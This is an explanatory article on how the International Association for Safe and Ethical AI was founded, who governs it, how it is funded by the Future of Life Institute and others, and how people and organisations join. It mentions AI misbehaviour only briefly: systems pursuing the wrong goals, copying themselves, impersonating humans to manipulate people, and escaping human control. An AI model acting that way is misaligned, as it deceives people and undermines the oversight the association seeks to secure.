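# The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI: founding, leadership and structure

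## How the association was founded in 2024

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI, pronounced "eye-see-eye") is a nonprofit membership organisation that works on research, policy, education and community-building in artificial intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the committee that set it up in 2024. Its mission is to ensure that AI systems are "guaranteed to operate safely and ...", according to *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), a grant notice from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. To that end, it aims to influence policy, encourage research, spread understanding of the problem and bring together people who share its mission. FLI used the same words in a second notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*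 (2026), in July 2026. *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, a description by Purdue University, a partner, omits "guaranteed" and gives the aim as AI systems that operate safely and ethically, to the benefit of all humanity.

### Russell, his research centre and the Bletchley summit

Russell wrote the standard university textbook on AI, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to *AI for Good Brain Trust*, a set of biographies from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. He also had some experience of international agreements before 2024, having developed a seismic monitoring system for the nuclear-test-ban treaty and worked for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

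In August 2016, Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that most of its first money came from a $5,555,550 grant by the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker. The centre set out to study how a machine could learn what people really want, instead of relying only on goals programmed in at the start. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) described the larger objective as "provably beneficial" AI. He meant that a system's builders must be able to prove that it will work across a wide range of situations, including ones they did not expect. The word "guaranteed" in IASEAI's mission seems to carry over this idea.

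Another part of the background is the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments, large technology companies and outside experts attended. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, 29 governments signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, committing to work together on safe AI. The declaration was a statement of intent and put no duties on companies.

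### From steering committee to first conference

The fullest public account of what happened next is by CDAC Network, a humanitarian network that later became an IASEAI affiliate. The account is second-hand and comes from a friendly source, since CDAC's executive director sits on the association's Council. According to CDAC, momentum towards cooperative governance of AI stalled after Bletchley, and in May 2024 a steering committee chaired by Russell came together to create "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". It says the association incorporated as a nonprofit in November 2024 and held its first conference in February 2025.

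"Stalled" may be too strong, since governments were still cooperating on AI safety in 2024. Two of their joint steps happened to fall in months that matter to the association's founding. In May, at a second summit in Seoul, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched a network of government AI safety institutes, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts. The institutes met in San Francisco on 21 November and formally started the network. Their mission statement, published by Canada's industry department as ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), lists bodies from nine countries and the European Commission and speaks of "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* was also hopeful, arguing that the summits could build on rules and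 commitments that the United States and China had already produced at home.

These institutes, though, describe themselves as technical organisations. They exist to advance the science of AI safety, and their network does not oblige companies to do anything. CDAC writes that IASEAI wants "enforceable governance frameworks that go beyond industry self-regulation". By that standard, little had changed since Bletchley and the founders' impatience is understandable, but "stalled" is too strong a description of cooperation in general.

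Mark Nitzberg, already the executive director of CHAI, became IASEAI's interim executive director in October 2024, according to The Org's *Mark Nitzberg*, an entry in an online directory of companies and their staff. No other public source appears to date the appointment. *Mark Nitzberg*, a profile on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, lists both jobs without a starting date. SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025), a contributor's biography from April 2025, mentions the CHAI post but not IASEAI, which is weak evidence against the October date because people often leave an interim second job out of a short biography. Although the date rests on one directory, it is plausible, since it puts him in place a month before incorporation and four months before a large conference that needed organising.

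The incorporation date has somewhat better support. Only CDAC gives the month, and it does not give the day. The year agrees with other accounts, and FLI was already calling IASEAI a nonprofit organisation on 1 February 2025. The exception is Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, which gives 2025 as the founding year. That entry is for the conference, so the date is probably that of the event, not the organisation.

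The conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, just before the French government's AI Action Summit. Admission was free but by invitation, and the organisers chose participants from those who had sent in a statement of interest or proposed a talk or poster. CDAC says the event drew thousands of participants, which seems too high for an invitation-only meeting in one conference centre unless the figure includes people who watched remotely. By then Russell was the association's president, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, a report on the event by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute.

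### The case for a new association

Neither Russell nor Nitzberg appears to have published a founding statement in 2024. The closest equivalent from that time is Russell's opening remarks in Paris. *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, an account of the event by the research firm Forrester, reports that he compared humanity to passengers about to board an aeroplane that has to stay in the air forever, with no safety standards in place. With this comparison, Russell argued for standards but did not specify who should press for them.

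He took up the second matter nearly a year later, on 29 January 2026, at the association's first question-and-answer webinar. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), on the website Stellar Moments, summarised the session. Russell complained that technology companies call for regulation in public while their lobbyists try to "eviscerate the European AI Act". Polls, meanwhile, show that people worry about what AI will do to jobs and to children, and about attempts to build machines smarter than all of humanity. People who feel this way have few organised channels for influencing policy, and on this view IASEAI's job is to provide one. Russell said that the companies, unlike the association, have trillions of dollars of capital behind them, but that the association's views are much closer to those of "the vast majority of people".

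The webinar also discussed a principle on lethal autonomous weapons that IASEAI was considering and that would bind its members, comparable to the American Medical Association's ban on doctors taking part in executions. A government can outlaw a weapon and a company can decline to sell one, but a rule that applies to individual scientists wherever they work requires an association they have joined.

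Russell's webinar remarks are uncertain evidence of why the association was founded in 2024. He spoke fourteen months after it was incorporated, and the record of the webinar is someone else's summary. Part of his argument also concerns events that happened after the steering committee began work in May 2024. He said that both American parties supported AI safety before the 2024 election, until venture capitalists pushed for deregulation and the Republican party, and then the US government, adopted their position. This change in American policy may have strengthened the case for an association, but it cannot have been the original reason for one.

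The word "ethical" in the name was also a deliberate choice. Research on AI safety has mostly dealt with keeping powerful systems under human control, while research on AI ethics has mostly dealt with harms such as bias and loss of privacy. The two fields developed separately, often with separate meetings and some mutual suspicion. IASEAI put them on one programme from the beginning. In Paris, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argued that there is a clear technical path by which AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals, and Derek Leben of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a way of combining several measures of fairness that draws on the philosopher John Rawls. Researchers from both fields also contributed papers to the second conference, though this doesn't mean that they agree. AAAI, the scientific society whose press published the papers in July 2026, lists 58 items, including a draft international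 agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact, and a paper by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller on how to unify the two fields.

### What already existed

A newcomer might reasonably ask why the founders did not join something. Two existing bodies came close to what they wanted.

The first is the Partnership on AI, which Google, IBM, Microsoft and other large technology companies founded in 2016 to work on responsible AI. It brought in universities and civil-society groups as partners. Companies still take part, and the European steering committee that the Partnership announced includes people from JP Morgan Chase, Mastercard and the law firm A&O Shearman, alongside the BBC and Mark Brakel, FLI's global director of policy. Involving companies has an advantage, because they are more likely to follow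 a practice they helped to write. From Russell's point of view, however, it makes it awkward for the organisation to campaign for binding rules that those companies oppose.

IASEAI chose to keep companies at a distance as backers, and this choice has a drawback. Forrester noted that academics, governments and leading figures from AI developers came to the Paris conference, while ordinary businesses that buy AI were "conspicuously absent". Its analyst thought this was a mistake, since those customers have the most leverage to demand safe products. Company researchers were welcome from the first day, and Dragan, who works for one of the biggest AI developers, gave a keynote.

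The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society that individual researchers join and that runs conferences and publishes papers. It runs a conference on AI, ethics and society with the Association for Computing Machinery. The ninth, held in Malmö in October 2026, invited work on morality, law and policy as well as computer science, and AAAI (2026) published its proceedings. IASEAI was therefore a late addition to the places where researchers could present work on the ethics of AI. But AAAI does not run a standing campaign. It mainly works on the science of AI as a whole, and most of its members did not join to lobby for safety law.

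In practice, IASEAI and AAAI cooperate. The final versions of papers accepted for IASEAI's 2026 conference went through a system that AAAI runs, and the papers carry AAAI's copyright line. The organisations also overlap in people. Francesca Rossi of IBM sits on an IASEAI committee, according to CDAC, and ITU's biography of her, evidently some years old, lists her as a board member of the Partnership on AI and the next president of AAAI. She presumably does not regard the three organisations as substitutes for one another.

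FLI was already a loud civil-society voice on AI risk, so the gap the founders saw was real but narrower than the phrase "a global civil-society voice" implies. The association was new in combining individual membership, like AAAI's, with a political programme closer to FLI's and no corporate backing.

### Nitzberg, Banifatemi and the part CHAI played

Nitzberg was an experienced manager. He has a doctorate in computer science from Harvard and worked at Bell Laboratories, Microsoft and Amazon. The Org also lists him as founding chief executive of The Blindsight Corporation and director of computer vision products at A9.com, Amazon's search subsidiary. He co-founded Akvo, which works to improve international development projects, and co-wrote *The AI Generation*, a book about AI's effects on values, trust and power around the world. His most relevant experience was at CHAI, which he had managed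 since February 2017, six months after its launch. By the autumn of 2024 he had spent more than seven years building an organisation around Russell's plans.

Amir Banifatemi, an IASEAI board member, came from outside Berkeley. He began his career at the European Space Agency. His OECD profile, *Amir Banifatemi*, says he led the AI competition at XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize contests, while managing two venture funds. He is now chief responsible AI officer at the technology services company Cognizant. His most relevant earlier work is AI for Good, the annual Geneva summit that ITU hosts. Cognizant says he "initiated the AI for Good movement", while the World Economic Forum's *Agile AI governance* describes him as "contributing to the establishment" of the summit. The second description is probably more accurate, since ITU's page names at least two other people as co-founders or co-creators.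 On either account, he had helped start an international AI gathering backed by a UN agency, and he was familiar with technical standards. It is unclear how early he became involved in IASEAI, as CDAC's account of the founding names only Russell.

CHAI's contribution is most visible in the association's people and ideas. CHAI's director chaired the steering committee, and its executive director became the association's executive director. CHAI had also brought safety and ethics together before. According to Russell's progress report, in the autumn of 2022 it held a workshop in Berkeley on provably safe and beneficial AI, with 51 participants from computer science, philosophy, law, defence and other fields, and a sister workshop online on the ethical design of AI. The report calls the two complementary because one group worked out what ethical design requires and the other worked out how to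 build systems that meet those requirements.

Russell also had government contacts before the association was founded. In the first half of 2023 alone, he met officials at 10 Downing Street, the staff of several US senators, a Singaporean minister and negotiators of the European Union's AI Act, and attended a meeting at the US State Department on "AI organizations and engagement". He and Banifatemi both belong to the OECD's expert group on AI futures, as his OECD profile, *Stuart Russell*, confirms. That may have helped the association secure the OECD's headquarters for its first conference, though no public account explains how it obtained the venue. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whom CHAI's report lists as an affiliate, spoke at the conference.

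Despite these links, IASEAI is not a branch of CHAI. CDAC does not mention the centre in its account, and the two organisations do different work. CHAI is a research group inside a university laboratory, while the association incorporated separately and recruits far beyond Berkeley. No public record shows whether CHAI also lent money, office space or paid staff time in 2024, though Nitzberg's double role makes some sharing of time likely.

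## Who governs the association

The association's board of directors is legally responsible for the nonprofit. Its three known members are Stuart Russell, Amir Banifatemi and Mark Nitzberg. Nitzberg is the board's secretary-treasurer and IASEAI's interim executive director, and he also manages CHAI. The association also has a few named staff, a steering committee that dates from the founding, and a Council, a larger body that develops its policies.

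### The board, the staff and Russell's title

Like most nonprofit boards, IASEAI's presumably hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the budget and can change the organisation's internal rules, though no public account describes its decisions. The board has three members, so two votes would normally carry a motion. Russell and Nitzberg, who have worked together at CHAI since 2017, could outvote Banifatemi, the only director from outside the centre, though there is no sign that they ever have.

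As a director, Nitzberg helps oversee his own work as executive director, and as treasurer he looks after the money he spends in that role. New organisations often combine posts like this because they have few people to fill them. Larger ones usually separate them so that someone other than the chief executive checks the accounts.

Loy Sheflott is the association's general manager and Julia Irwin is its interim associate executive director. It is unclear whether these jobs are paid. Stellar Moments writes in its summary of the January 2026 webinar that IASEAI "runs entirely on volunteers". That would be surprising for an organisation that had a general manager and had already received a $1.85 million grant for general support from the Future of Life Institute. Perhaps the remark was about the Council and its committees, whose known members have jobs elsewhere.

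Russell's title varies between sources. The Schwartz Reisman Institute called him president in 2025, while Stellar Moments has "President pro tempore", meaning that he holds the office until the association makes a permanent arrangement. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, a record of a session at the February 2026 AI summit in Delhi, lists him as the association's "Director". That title can be set aside because the speaker list is evidently machine-made. It abbreviates the association's name to "ICI", which is how software might well spell "eye-see-eye". "President pro tempore" is probably the exact title, since it comes from the association's own event and is an odd phrase for a summariser to invent. "President" would then be a short form.

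No one has announced that any of these posts changed hands in 2026. Nitzberg was still interim director at the January webinar, fifteen months after the start date The Org lists. Of the four people with known executive titles, all but Sheflott have titles that sound temporary.

### The steering committee

The steering committee had 14 members in 2025. Descriptions of the association from 2026 no longer list them, with no public explanation. The committee may have disbanded once the Council took over policy work, or it may continue without publicity. The 2025 list is best read as a record of who publicly supported the association in its first year.

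Most were senior people with other large commitments. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He is co-president of the research organisation LawZero and, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, co-chairs the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University and a former senior policy adviser at OpenAI, according to ARI's *Board of Advisors*. Max Tegmark is president of FLI, the association's main known funder, according to the FLI newsletter *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken*.

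Two members worked for large technology companies. Eric Horvitz is at Microsoft, and Francesca Rossi is an IBM Fellow and the company's global leader for AI ethics. IASEAI refuses corporate gifts but evidently accepted corporate employees on the committee. The committee also included heads of think tanks and two members at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Tsinghua members gave the association a link to China that would be useful to Russell's case. At the webinar, he rejected the argument that the United States must deregulate to compete with China, saying that China has "maybe the strictest AI regulation in the world".

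Several members already worked together elsewhere. Russell and Hadfield both advise ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists Russell and Horvitz as speakers in a discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), with Rossi as moderator. Starting with existing contacts is natural for a founder and helped the new organisation look serious quickly, but it also meant that the committee was not a broad cross-section of the civil society it hoped to speak for.

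### Two research communities on one committee

The committee was unusual because it included both people known for work on AI ethics, such as Rossi, and people known for warning about extreme risks, such as Bengio and Tegmark. Researchers from the two fields seldom engage with each other, even in their papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to measure how often they do.

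Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, reaching 1,780 papers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then processed the full texts, except for 19 that were unavailable online. It gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engaged with the other field and one for how far it brought the two fields' ideas together. The researchers used these scores to sort the papers into four groups.

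| Attitude to the other field | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Not engaging with the other field's concerns in any substantial way | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other field while pursuing a separate agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Setting out disagreements and looking for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | 32 |

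Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, and bridging for only about one in sixty. Confrontation is more common in ethics papers than in safety papers, while coexistence and bridging are less common.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields. But their scoring cannot detect a refusal, because any paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest mark for engagement. Someone who writes about bias in a hiring tool may have no reason to discuss systems that escape human control. The 95.4% figure is therefore good evidence that researchers in the two fields work separately, but not that they dislike each other.

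The study found the familiar differences in subject matter, but also shared concerns, including transparency and weak governance, and it recommends that the two communities work together on problems like these. It is more cautious about merging them, which might not be feasible because they have different priorities and sources of funding, and might not be desirable because separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry.

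Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention IASEAI's launch as a sign that bridging is under way. According to her home page, Kasirzadeh was programme co-chair of the association's 2025 and 2026 conferences. She also sits on the steering committee of one of the two ethics conferences in the sample. Her opinion of the association may have influenced the favourable mention, but it does not affect the counts.

Putting both communities on one committee does not make them cooperate. The study describes compartmentalised coexistence, in which people share conferences and panels and state their own priorities but avoid the hard questions about how those priorities fit together. A steering committee of eminent people who rarely meet could easily work like that. Bridging requires people from both sides to argue in a structured way, define a problem together or draft a joint proposal. At IASEAI, that work would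 fall mainly to the Council.

### The Council and its committees

The Council develops the association's policies and gives strategic guidance across four pillars: community, research, policy and education. It was active by January 2026. CDAC Network calls it the "inaugural Council", which implies that the association expects to have others.

Council members sit on committees. The Community Committee is the only one with publicly known members, though the four pillars suggest that there are committees for research, policy and education too. CDAC names six of its members:

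- Helen McElhinney, executive director of CDAC
- Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face
- Gaia Marcus, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body
- Francesca Rossi, of IBM
- Tara Steele, of the Safe AI for Children Alliance

CDAC does not name all the Council's members, and the Council's size is not public. *Tara Steele*, a speaker biography from Children and Screens, independently confirms that Steele is a member. She was an intelligence officer in British law enforcement before she turned to AI, and says she wants to bridge AI ethics, governance and long-term safety. Rossi is the only person known to have served on both the steering committee and the Council.

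The six differ from the steering committee. Several of them run or represent organisations that deal with the people AI affects, such as children and people caught up in disasters, and none is known mainly for work on extreme risk. The public record is too thin to tell whether the other committees are similar. If they are, the Council leans towards ethics. If the safety researchers are mostly on a research committee, the association has divided the work between the two communities in just the way Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about.

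### McElhinney's working group

Working groups on particular subjects sit below the committees. The best-documented is McElhinney's, on transparency and the "right to know". When CDAC became an affiliate, it announced the group along with her appointment to the Council.

CDAC describes the right as people's right to know when AI systems are shaping decisions about them. Stellar Moments lists a narrower right among the association's 2026 policy priorities, the right to know whether one is dealing with a machine or a human. The difference matters in McElhinney's field. If an aid agency used software to rank families for cash payments, a family might deal only with human staff and never learn that a program had put them at the bottom of the list. Only the broader right would help that family, since a rule that chatbots must identify themselves would not apply. The working group may have widened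 the narrower priority, or the webinar summary may have shortened a broader one.

The example also suggests that working groups form when a Council member takes charge of a subject she already works on, even if it falls outside her own committee's pillar. McElhinney sits on the community side, but the right to know comes under policy. There are no published rules on who may propose a group, who approves it or how its conclusions become the association's position.

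McElhinney has a practical interest in the subject as well as expertise. She is the founding architect of the SAFE AI initiative, and CDAC describes the right to know as a fundamental part of the framework that the initiative is preparing. Her working group could therefore produce ideas that serve both organisations. This arrangement is common and mostly useful, because volunteers work hardest on what they already care about, but it gives a group's chair considerable influence over what the association recommends.

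### From 50 proposals to a short list

The Council's most visible decision so far is its choice of priorities for 2026. It began with about 50 proposals and cut them down to a few goals under each pillar, as Stellar Moments reports. The policy goals are the most specific:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine or a human
- privacy standards, so that companies do not share people's conversations with AI or use them for training
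- limits on lethal autonomous weapons
- "red lines" that AI systems must not cross, such as copying themselves, giving advice on biological weapons or impersonating humans
- rules against systems that make children emotionally dependent on them

Developers would have to prove before release that their systems comply with the red lines. The association also wants research into mathematical methods that can guarantee how a system will behave, which is close to Russell's long-standing programme at CHAI. It aims to increase membership and participation, and to improve public understanding of AI's risks. It is also seeking a formal liaison with ISO, the international standards body, and accreditation from the UN and UNESCO, and plans to set up regional chapters.

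The policy list draws on both research communities. Privacy and the protection of children are familiar subjects in AI ethics, while self-copying systems and biological weapons come from the safety side. Most of the items could have been written by one community alone, but a ban on machines that pose as humans addresses the concerns of both. It protects people's right to know when they are dealing with a machine, and it removes a means by which a dangerous system might manipulate them. Impersonation therefore looks like a promising subject if the association wants its two halves to work together.

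It is unclear how far the list is Russell's own. The red lines and the demand for mathematical guarantees match his views, but at the same webinar he also argued at length for making AI companies legally liable for harm, and for computer chips that check whether software is safe before running it. Neither idea is among the policy priorities in the summary. The Council may have made up its own mind, though a summary of a session lasting an hour and forty-two minutes could easily have left something out. The summary also leaves out who submitted the 50 proposals and whether the Council voted on them.

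### Who chooses the people in charge

A three-person board with interim officers is quite normal for a two-year-old nonprofit. It is unclear who chooses the Council, or whether the association's members elect anyone. CDAC says that McElhinney was "appointed" but not by whom. The word suggests that she was not elected, and the board most likely chose her, but this is a guess.

No published bylaws, call for candidates or election result can be found outside the association's website. Bylaws very probably exist, because a nonprofit corporation normally adopts them when it is set up. They would settle most of the open questions about governance, including how long directors serve, who can remove them, and whether the Council's decisions are binding on the board or only advisory.

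Other membership associations are more open about this. The Association for Information Systems (AIS), an academic society, publishes its bylaws. Under these, individual members may vote, nominate candidates and stand for office, although the council can restrict these rights for students. Members agree to follow the society's codes, including later changes to them. Only the president or the executive director may speak officially for the society.

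There is a reasonable case for appointing IASEAI's first Council. An election in the first year would have had a small electorate, and whichever research community had signed up more members could have taken most of the seats. By appointing the Council, the founders could balance ethics against safety, and researchers against people who run charities. This argument weakens as the association grows, and it had more than 2,000 members by the time CDAC joined. Russell also presents IASEAI as a channel for the views of ordinary people, but that is harder to claim when its own members may have no vote.

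The proposed principle on autonomous weapons would make the question of who governs IASEAI pressing, because the principle would bind members individually. AIS members also accept binding codes, but they can vote for the people who run the society. If IASEAI's board or Council adopted the weapons principle without a member vote, members who disagreed might have no option but to resign.

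## Legal form, funding and independence from companies

IASEAI is an American corporation whose legal name is International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Inc. Impala, a database of nonprofits that draws on US Internal Revenue Service records, lists it as tax-exempt, with headquarters in San Diego, California. Gifts to it are also tax-deductible. This combination almost always means a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, though Impala's public profile does not give the section number. The profile is easy to miss because it misspells the end of the name as "Artificial Interllige".

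The association has a San Diego address but may be incorporated outside California, since American nonprofits often incorporate in one state and work in another. No state registration can be found. Russell and Nitzberg work in Berkeley, in Northern California, so the San Diego address may belong to a manager or an accountant.

Some descriptions of the association give Paris as its headquarters, but no French registration can be found. The confusion may come from its conferences there, which an American charity can hold without setting up a French organisation. The first was at the OECD. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reports that the second, in 2026, brought more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO House.

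### What charity status involves

Charity status limits how IASEAI can try to change the law. A 501(c)(3) organisation may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying for or against legislation cannot be a substantial part of its work. It can still publish research, educate the public and argue for safety standards in general terms. Russell presents IASEAI as a counterweight to the technology companies' lobbyists, but as a charity it could not lobby on a large scale even if it had their money.

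Most charities must also file Form 990, a public annual return that covers income, spending and the pay of directors and senior staff. It includes the number of employees and volunteers, and shows whether the organisation has a written conflict-of-interest policy. One return would resolve many of the open questions about IASEAI, but Impala has none on file.

IASEAI probably had to file the full nonprofit tax return. The shorter version is available only to organisations with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets, according to *Future Of Life Institute*, part of ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns. IASEAI received $1.5 million from FLI in 2024 alone.

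The missing return may have an innocent explanation. An organisation that incorporated in November 2024 could choose a first financial year ending as late as October 2025. With an extension, its return would then be due in September 2026, and returns often take months to reach public databases. Impala also notes that the association is not on the IRS's list of charities that have automatically lost their status, but this offers little reassurance because charities lose their status this way only after three consecutive years without a return, and IASEAI has existed for two.

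### The grants from the Future of Life Institute

Without a return from the association, the evidence about its funding comes from its donors. FLI has published two grants totalling $3.8 million, one of $1.85 million and one of $1.95 million. It lists both as amounts "recommended", which may differ from the amounts paid.

Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile based on FLI's tax returns, lists the first grant to IASEAI as $1.5 million in 2024. FLI's audited *Financial Statements* for the following year imply that it owed nothing to any grant recipient at the end of 2024. It must therefore have paid the $1.5 million by 31 December, within two months of IASEAI's incorporation. FLI did not publish its page about the grant until February 2025.

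The other $350,000 is harder to trace. FLI records a grant as an expense once it has promised the money unconditionally, so it presumably had not done so for this part by the end of 2024. It may have attached a condition, made the promise later or never paid the money. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, another profile built on tax data, dates a $1.5 million grant to 2025. This is almost certainly the same grant rather than an extra payment, because Kindora's totals for FLI's income and assets match the 2024 return.

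The second grant dates from 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the page in July 2026, but its *2025 Grants* lists general support for IASEAI among that year's awards. At the end of 2025, FLI owed its grant recipients only $43,000 in total. If it had promised the $1.95 million unconditionally during the year, the association had received nearly all of it before the January 2026 webinar. No FLI award for 2026 is public yet, but one could exist, given how long FLI took to publish the last one.

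Both grants are for general support, so IASEAI can spend them on any part of its charitable work, including salaries, conferences and rent. General support gives the funder less control than a project grant, which ties the money to an agreed task. It is especially useful to a new organisation, whose plans may change several times in its first year.

### Other donors

The only other confirmed donor is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that works with CHAI. Impala counts two grants to the association in 2024, one from BERI and one from FLI, with a median of $875,000. The median of two figures is their average, so BERI must have given about $250,000, since FLI gave $1.5 million.

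| Funder | Year of award | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 2024 | $1.85 million recommended, of which $1.5 million paid in 2024 | FLI's grant page and tax return |
| BERI | 2024 | About $250,000 | Calculated from Impala's figures |
| FLI | 2025 | $1.95 million recommended | FLI's grant pages |

Of IASEAI's recorded funding, BERI's grant has the closest connection to CHAI, although it did not come from CHAI itself. The two donors are also linked, as FLI gave BERI $365,000 in 2024 for its collaboration with CHAI, according to Grantable. There is no evidence that any of this money reached IASEAI, but it means that BERI is not an entirely separate source of support from FLI.

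No grant to the association can be found from the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), two other large funders of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI, but that was for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing power.

The OECD and UNESCO provided the conference venues, but it is unclear whether they charged for them. The 2025 conference was free to attend, so ticket sales did not fund it.

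The association may have donors who are not publicly known. Impala's count would miss gifts from individuals and probably from foreign foundations. A Form 990 might not identify these donors either, because the public version of a charity's return usually omits donors' names. Membership fees are another possible source of income.

### Corporate gifts and volunteers

According to a Stellar Moments summary of Russell's webinar, IASEAI "doesn't accept corporate gifts" to stay independent of large technology companies. This is thin evidence for such an important policy. The summary appears to be machine-made, and no transcript of the webinar or written policy on gifts can be found outside the association's own website. The claim is still believable, since it fits Russell's criticism of the companies and no corporate donor has come to light.

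A cheque from Microsoft would clearly be a corporate gift. It is less clear whether the term also covers a company sponsoring a conference dinner, paying its employees' travel costs or matching their personal donations, or a charitable foundation passing on a company's money. CDAC Network says that IASEAI's affiliates include organisations from industry. If they pay to belong, some company money reaches the association as fees.

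The grants also cast doubt on the summary's claim that IASEAI runs entirely on volunteers. It seems more likely that IASEAI pays someone, though it could have spent $3.8 million on two conferences and some contractors, or it may have saved much of the money. FLI, a much larger organisation with a payroll of $5 million, spent $1.7 million on travel and events in the whole of 2025. Russell and Nitzberg have jobs at Berkeley and may well serve unpaid, as many nonprofit directors do, but a general manager is less likely to be a volunteer.

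### Independent of whom?

Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank that joined IASEAI that November, describes it as "an independent, non-profit organisation". The association's finances support the claim that it is independent of AI companies. It refuses company money, and its main funder, FLI, does not appear to be passing any on.

FLI's accounts show that 99% of its income in 2025 came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit that gave it $45.2 million. According to Kindora, FLI had set up Lightcone with a grant of $162.6 million, so much of that $45.2 million was probably FLI's own money. FLI's fortune dates from 2021, when it took in $670.5 million in contributions. FLI credits a "large and unconditional donation" that year from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. IASEAI's main funding therefore seems to come indirectly from a cryptocurrency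 fortune, not from a company that builds AI.

IASEAI does not accept money from companies, but some members of its board and steering committee work for them. The steering committee includes Microsoft and IBM employees, though it has no known power over the budget. Banifatemi's position matters more because he is a Cognizant executive with a vote on the board. Cognizant sells AI services to other businesses and could gain or lose from the rules that IASEAI proposes. There is no sign that he has favoured the company.

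IASEAI's independence from FLI is more doubtful. FLI supplied about 86% of the grant money that IASEAI is known to have received in 2024, and all of the known money since. Losing FLI's funding would be a crisis for the association, whereas the second grant was about 7% of what FLI gave away in 2025. FLI also campaigns for policies, and its accounts are in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, was on IASEAI's steering committee, so he helped to launch an organisation that his institute was funding.

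FLI could influence IASEAI without giving orders. It paid for the association's last two years, and IASEAI's leaders may hope it will pay for the next two. If the Council wanted to oppose one of FLI's campaigns, someone would surely mention the budget. General support lets the association spend its current grant as it likes, but the pressure remains because another grant is not guaranteed.

In IASEAI's defence, Tegmark is not one of its known directors, so he has no vote on its board. FLI's accounts list the other nonprofits whose boards include FLI's executive director, and IASEAI is not among them. The steering committee was also mixed enough that no single interest controlled it, since Tegmark sat alongside employees of two companies that his institute wants governments to regulate more strictly.

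The association's policies also offer some evidence about FLI's influence. FLI became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. A pause is not among IASEAI's reported policy priorities for 2026, and an association that followed its funder would probably have put one near the top. But the two organisations agree on a great deal, and Russell signed the 2023 letter himself. He would hold many of the same views without FLI's money, which makes any influence hard to detect.

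IASEAI appears not to have published any conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules normally require people to declare an outside interest and stay out of decisions that affect it. They could cover Banifatemi's job at Cognizant, and Tegmark's position if he still advises the association. They would do much less about IASEAI's dependence on FLI's funding, which will last until the association finds another large donor or its members contribute a large share of the budget.

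## How individuals and organisations join

Individuals join IASEAI as members and organisations join as affiliates, though affiliates use the terms loosely. Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI calls itself an "affiliate member". ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and peace, uses "Member and Affiliate" on its news page *IASEAI*.

### Individual members

Membership seems to be open to people in any country and many lines of work. Renaissance Numérique describes the association as a gathering of experts from universities, policy groups, civil society, industry and other fields. It is unclear whether applicants must be experts. A strict expertise requirement would fit poorly with Russell's aim of speaking for the general public, because it would exclude a worried parent or schoolteacher.

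The association's application procedure, membership fee and voting rules are not public outside its own website. Any fee is unlikely to change its finances much. At $50 a year, 2,000 members would bring in $100,000, about a twentieth of the Future of Life Institute's second grant.

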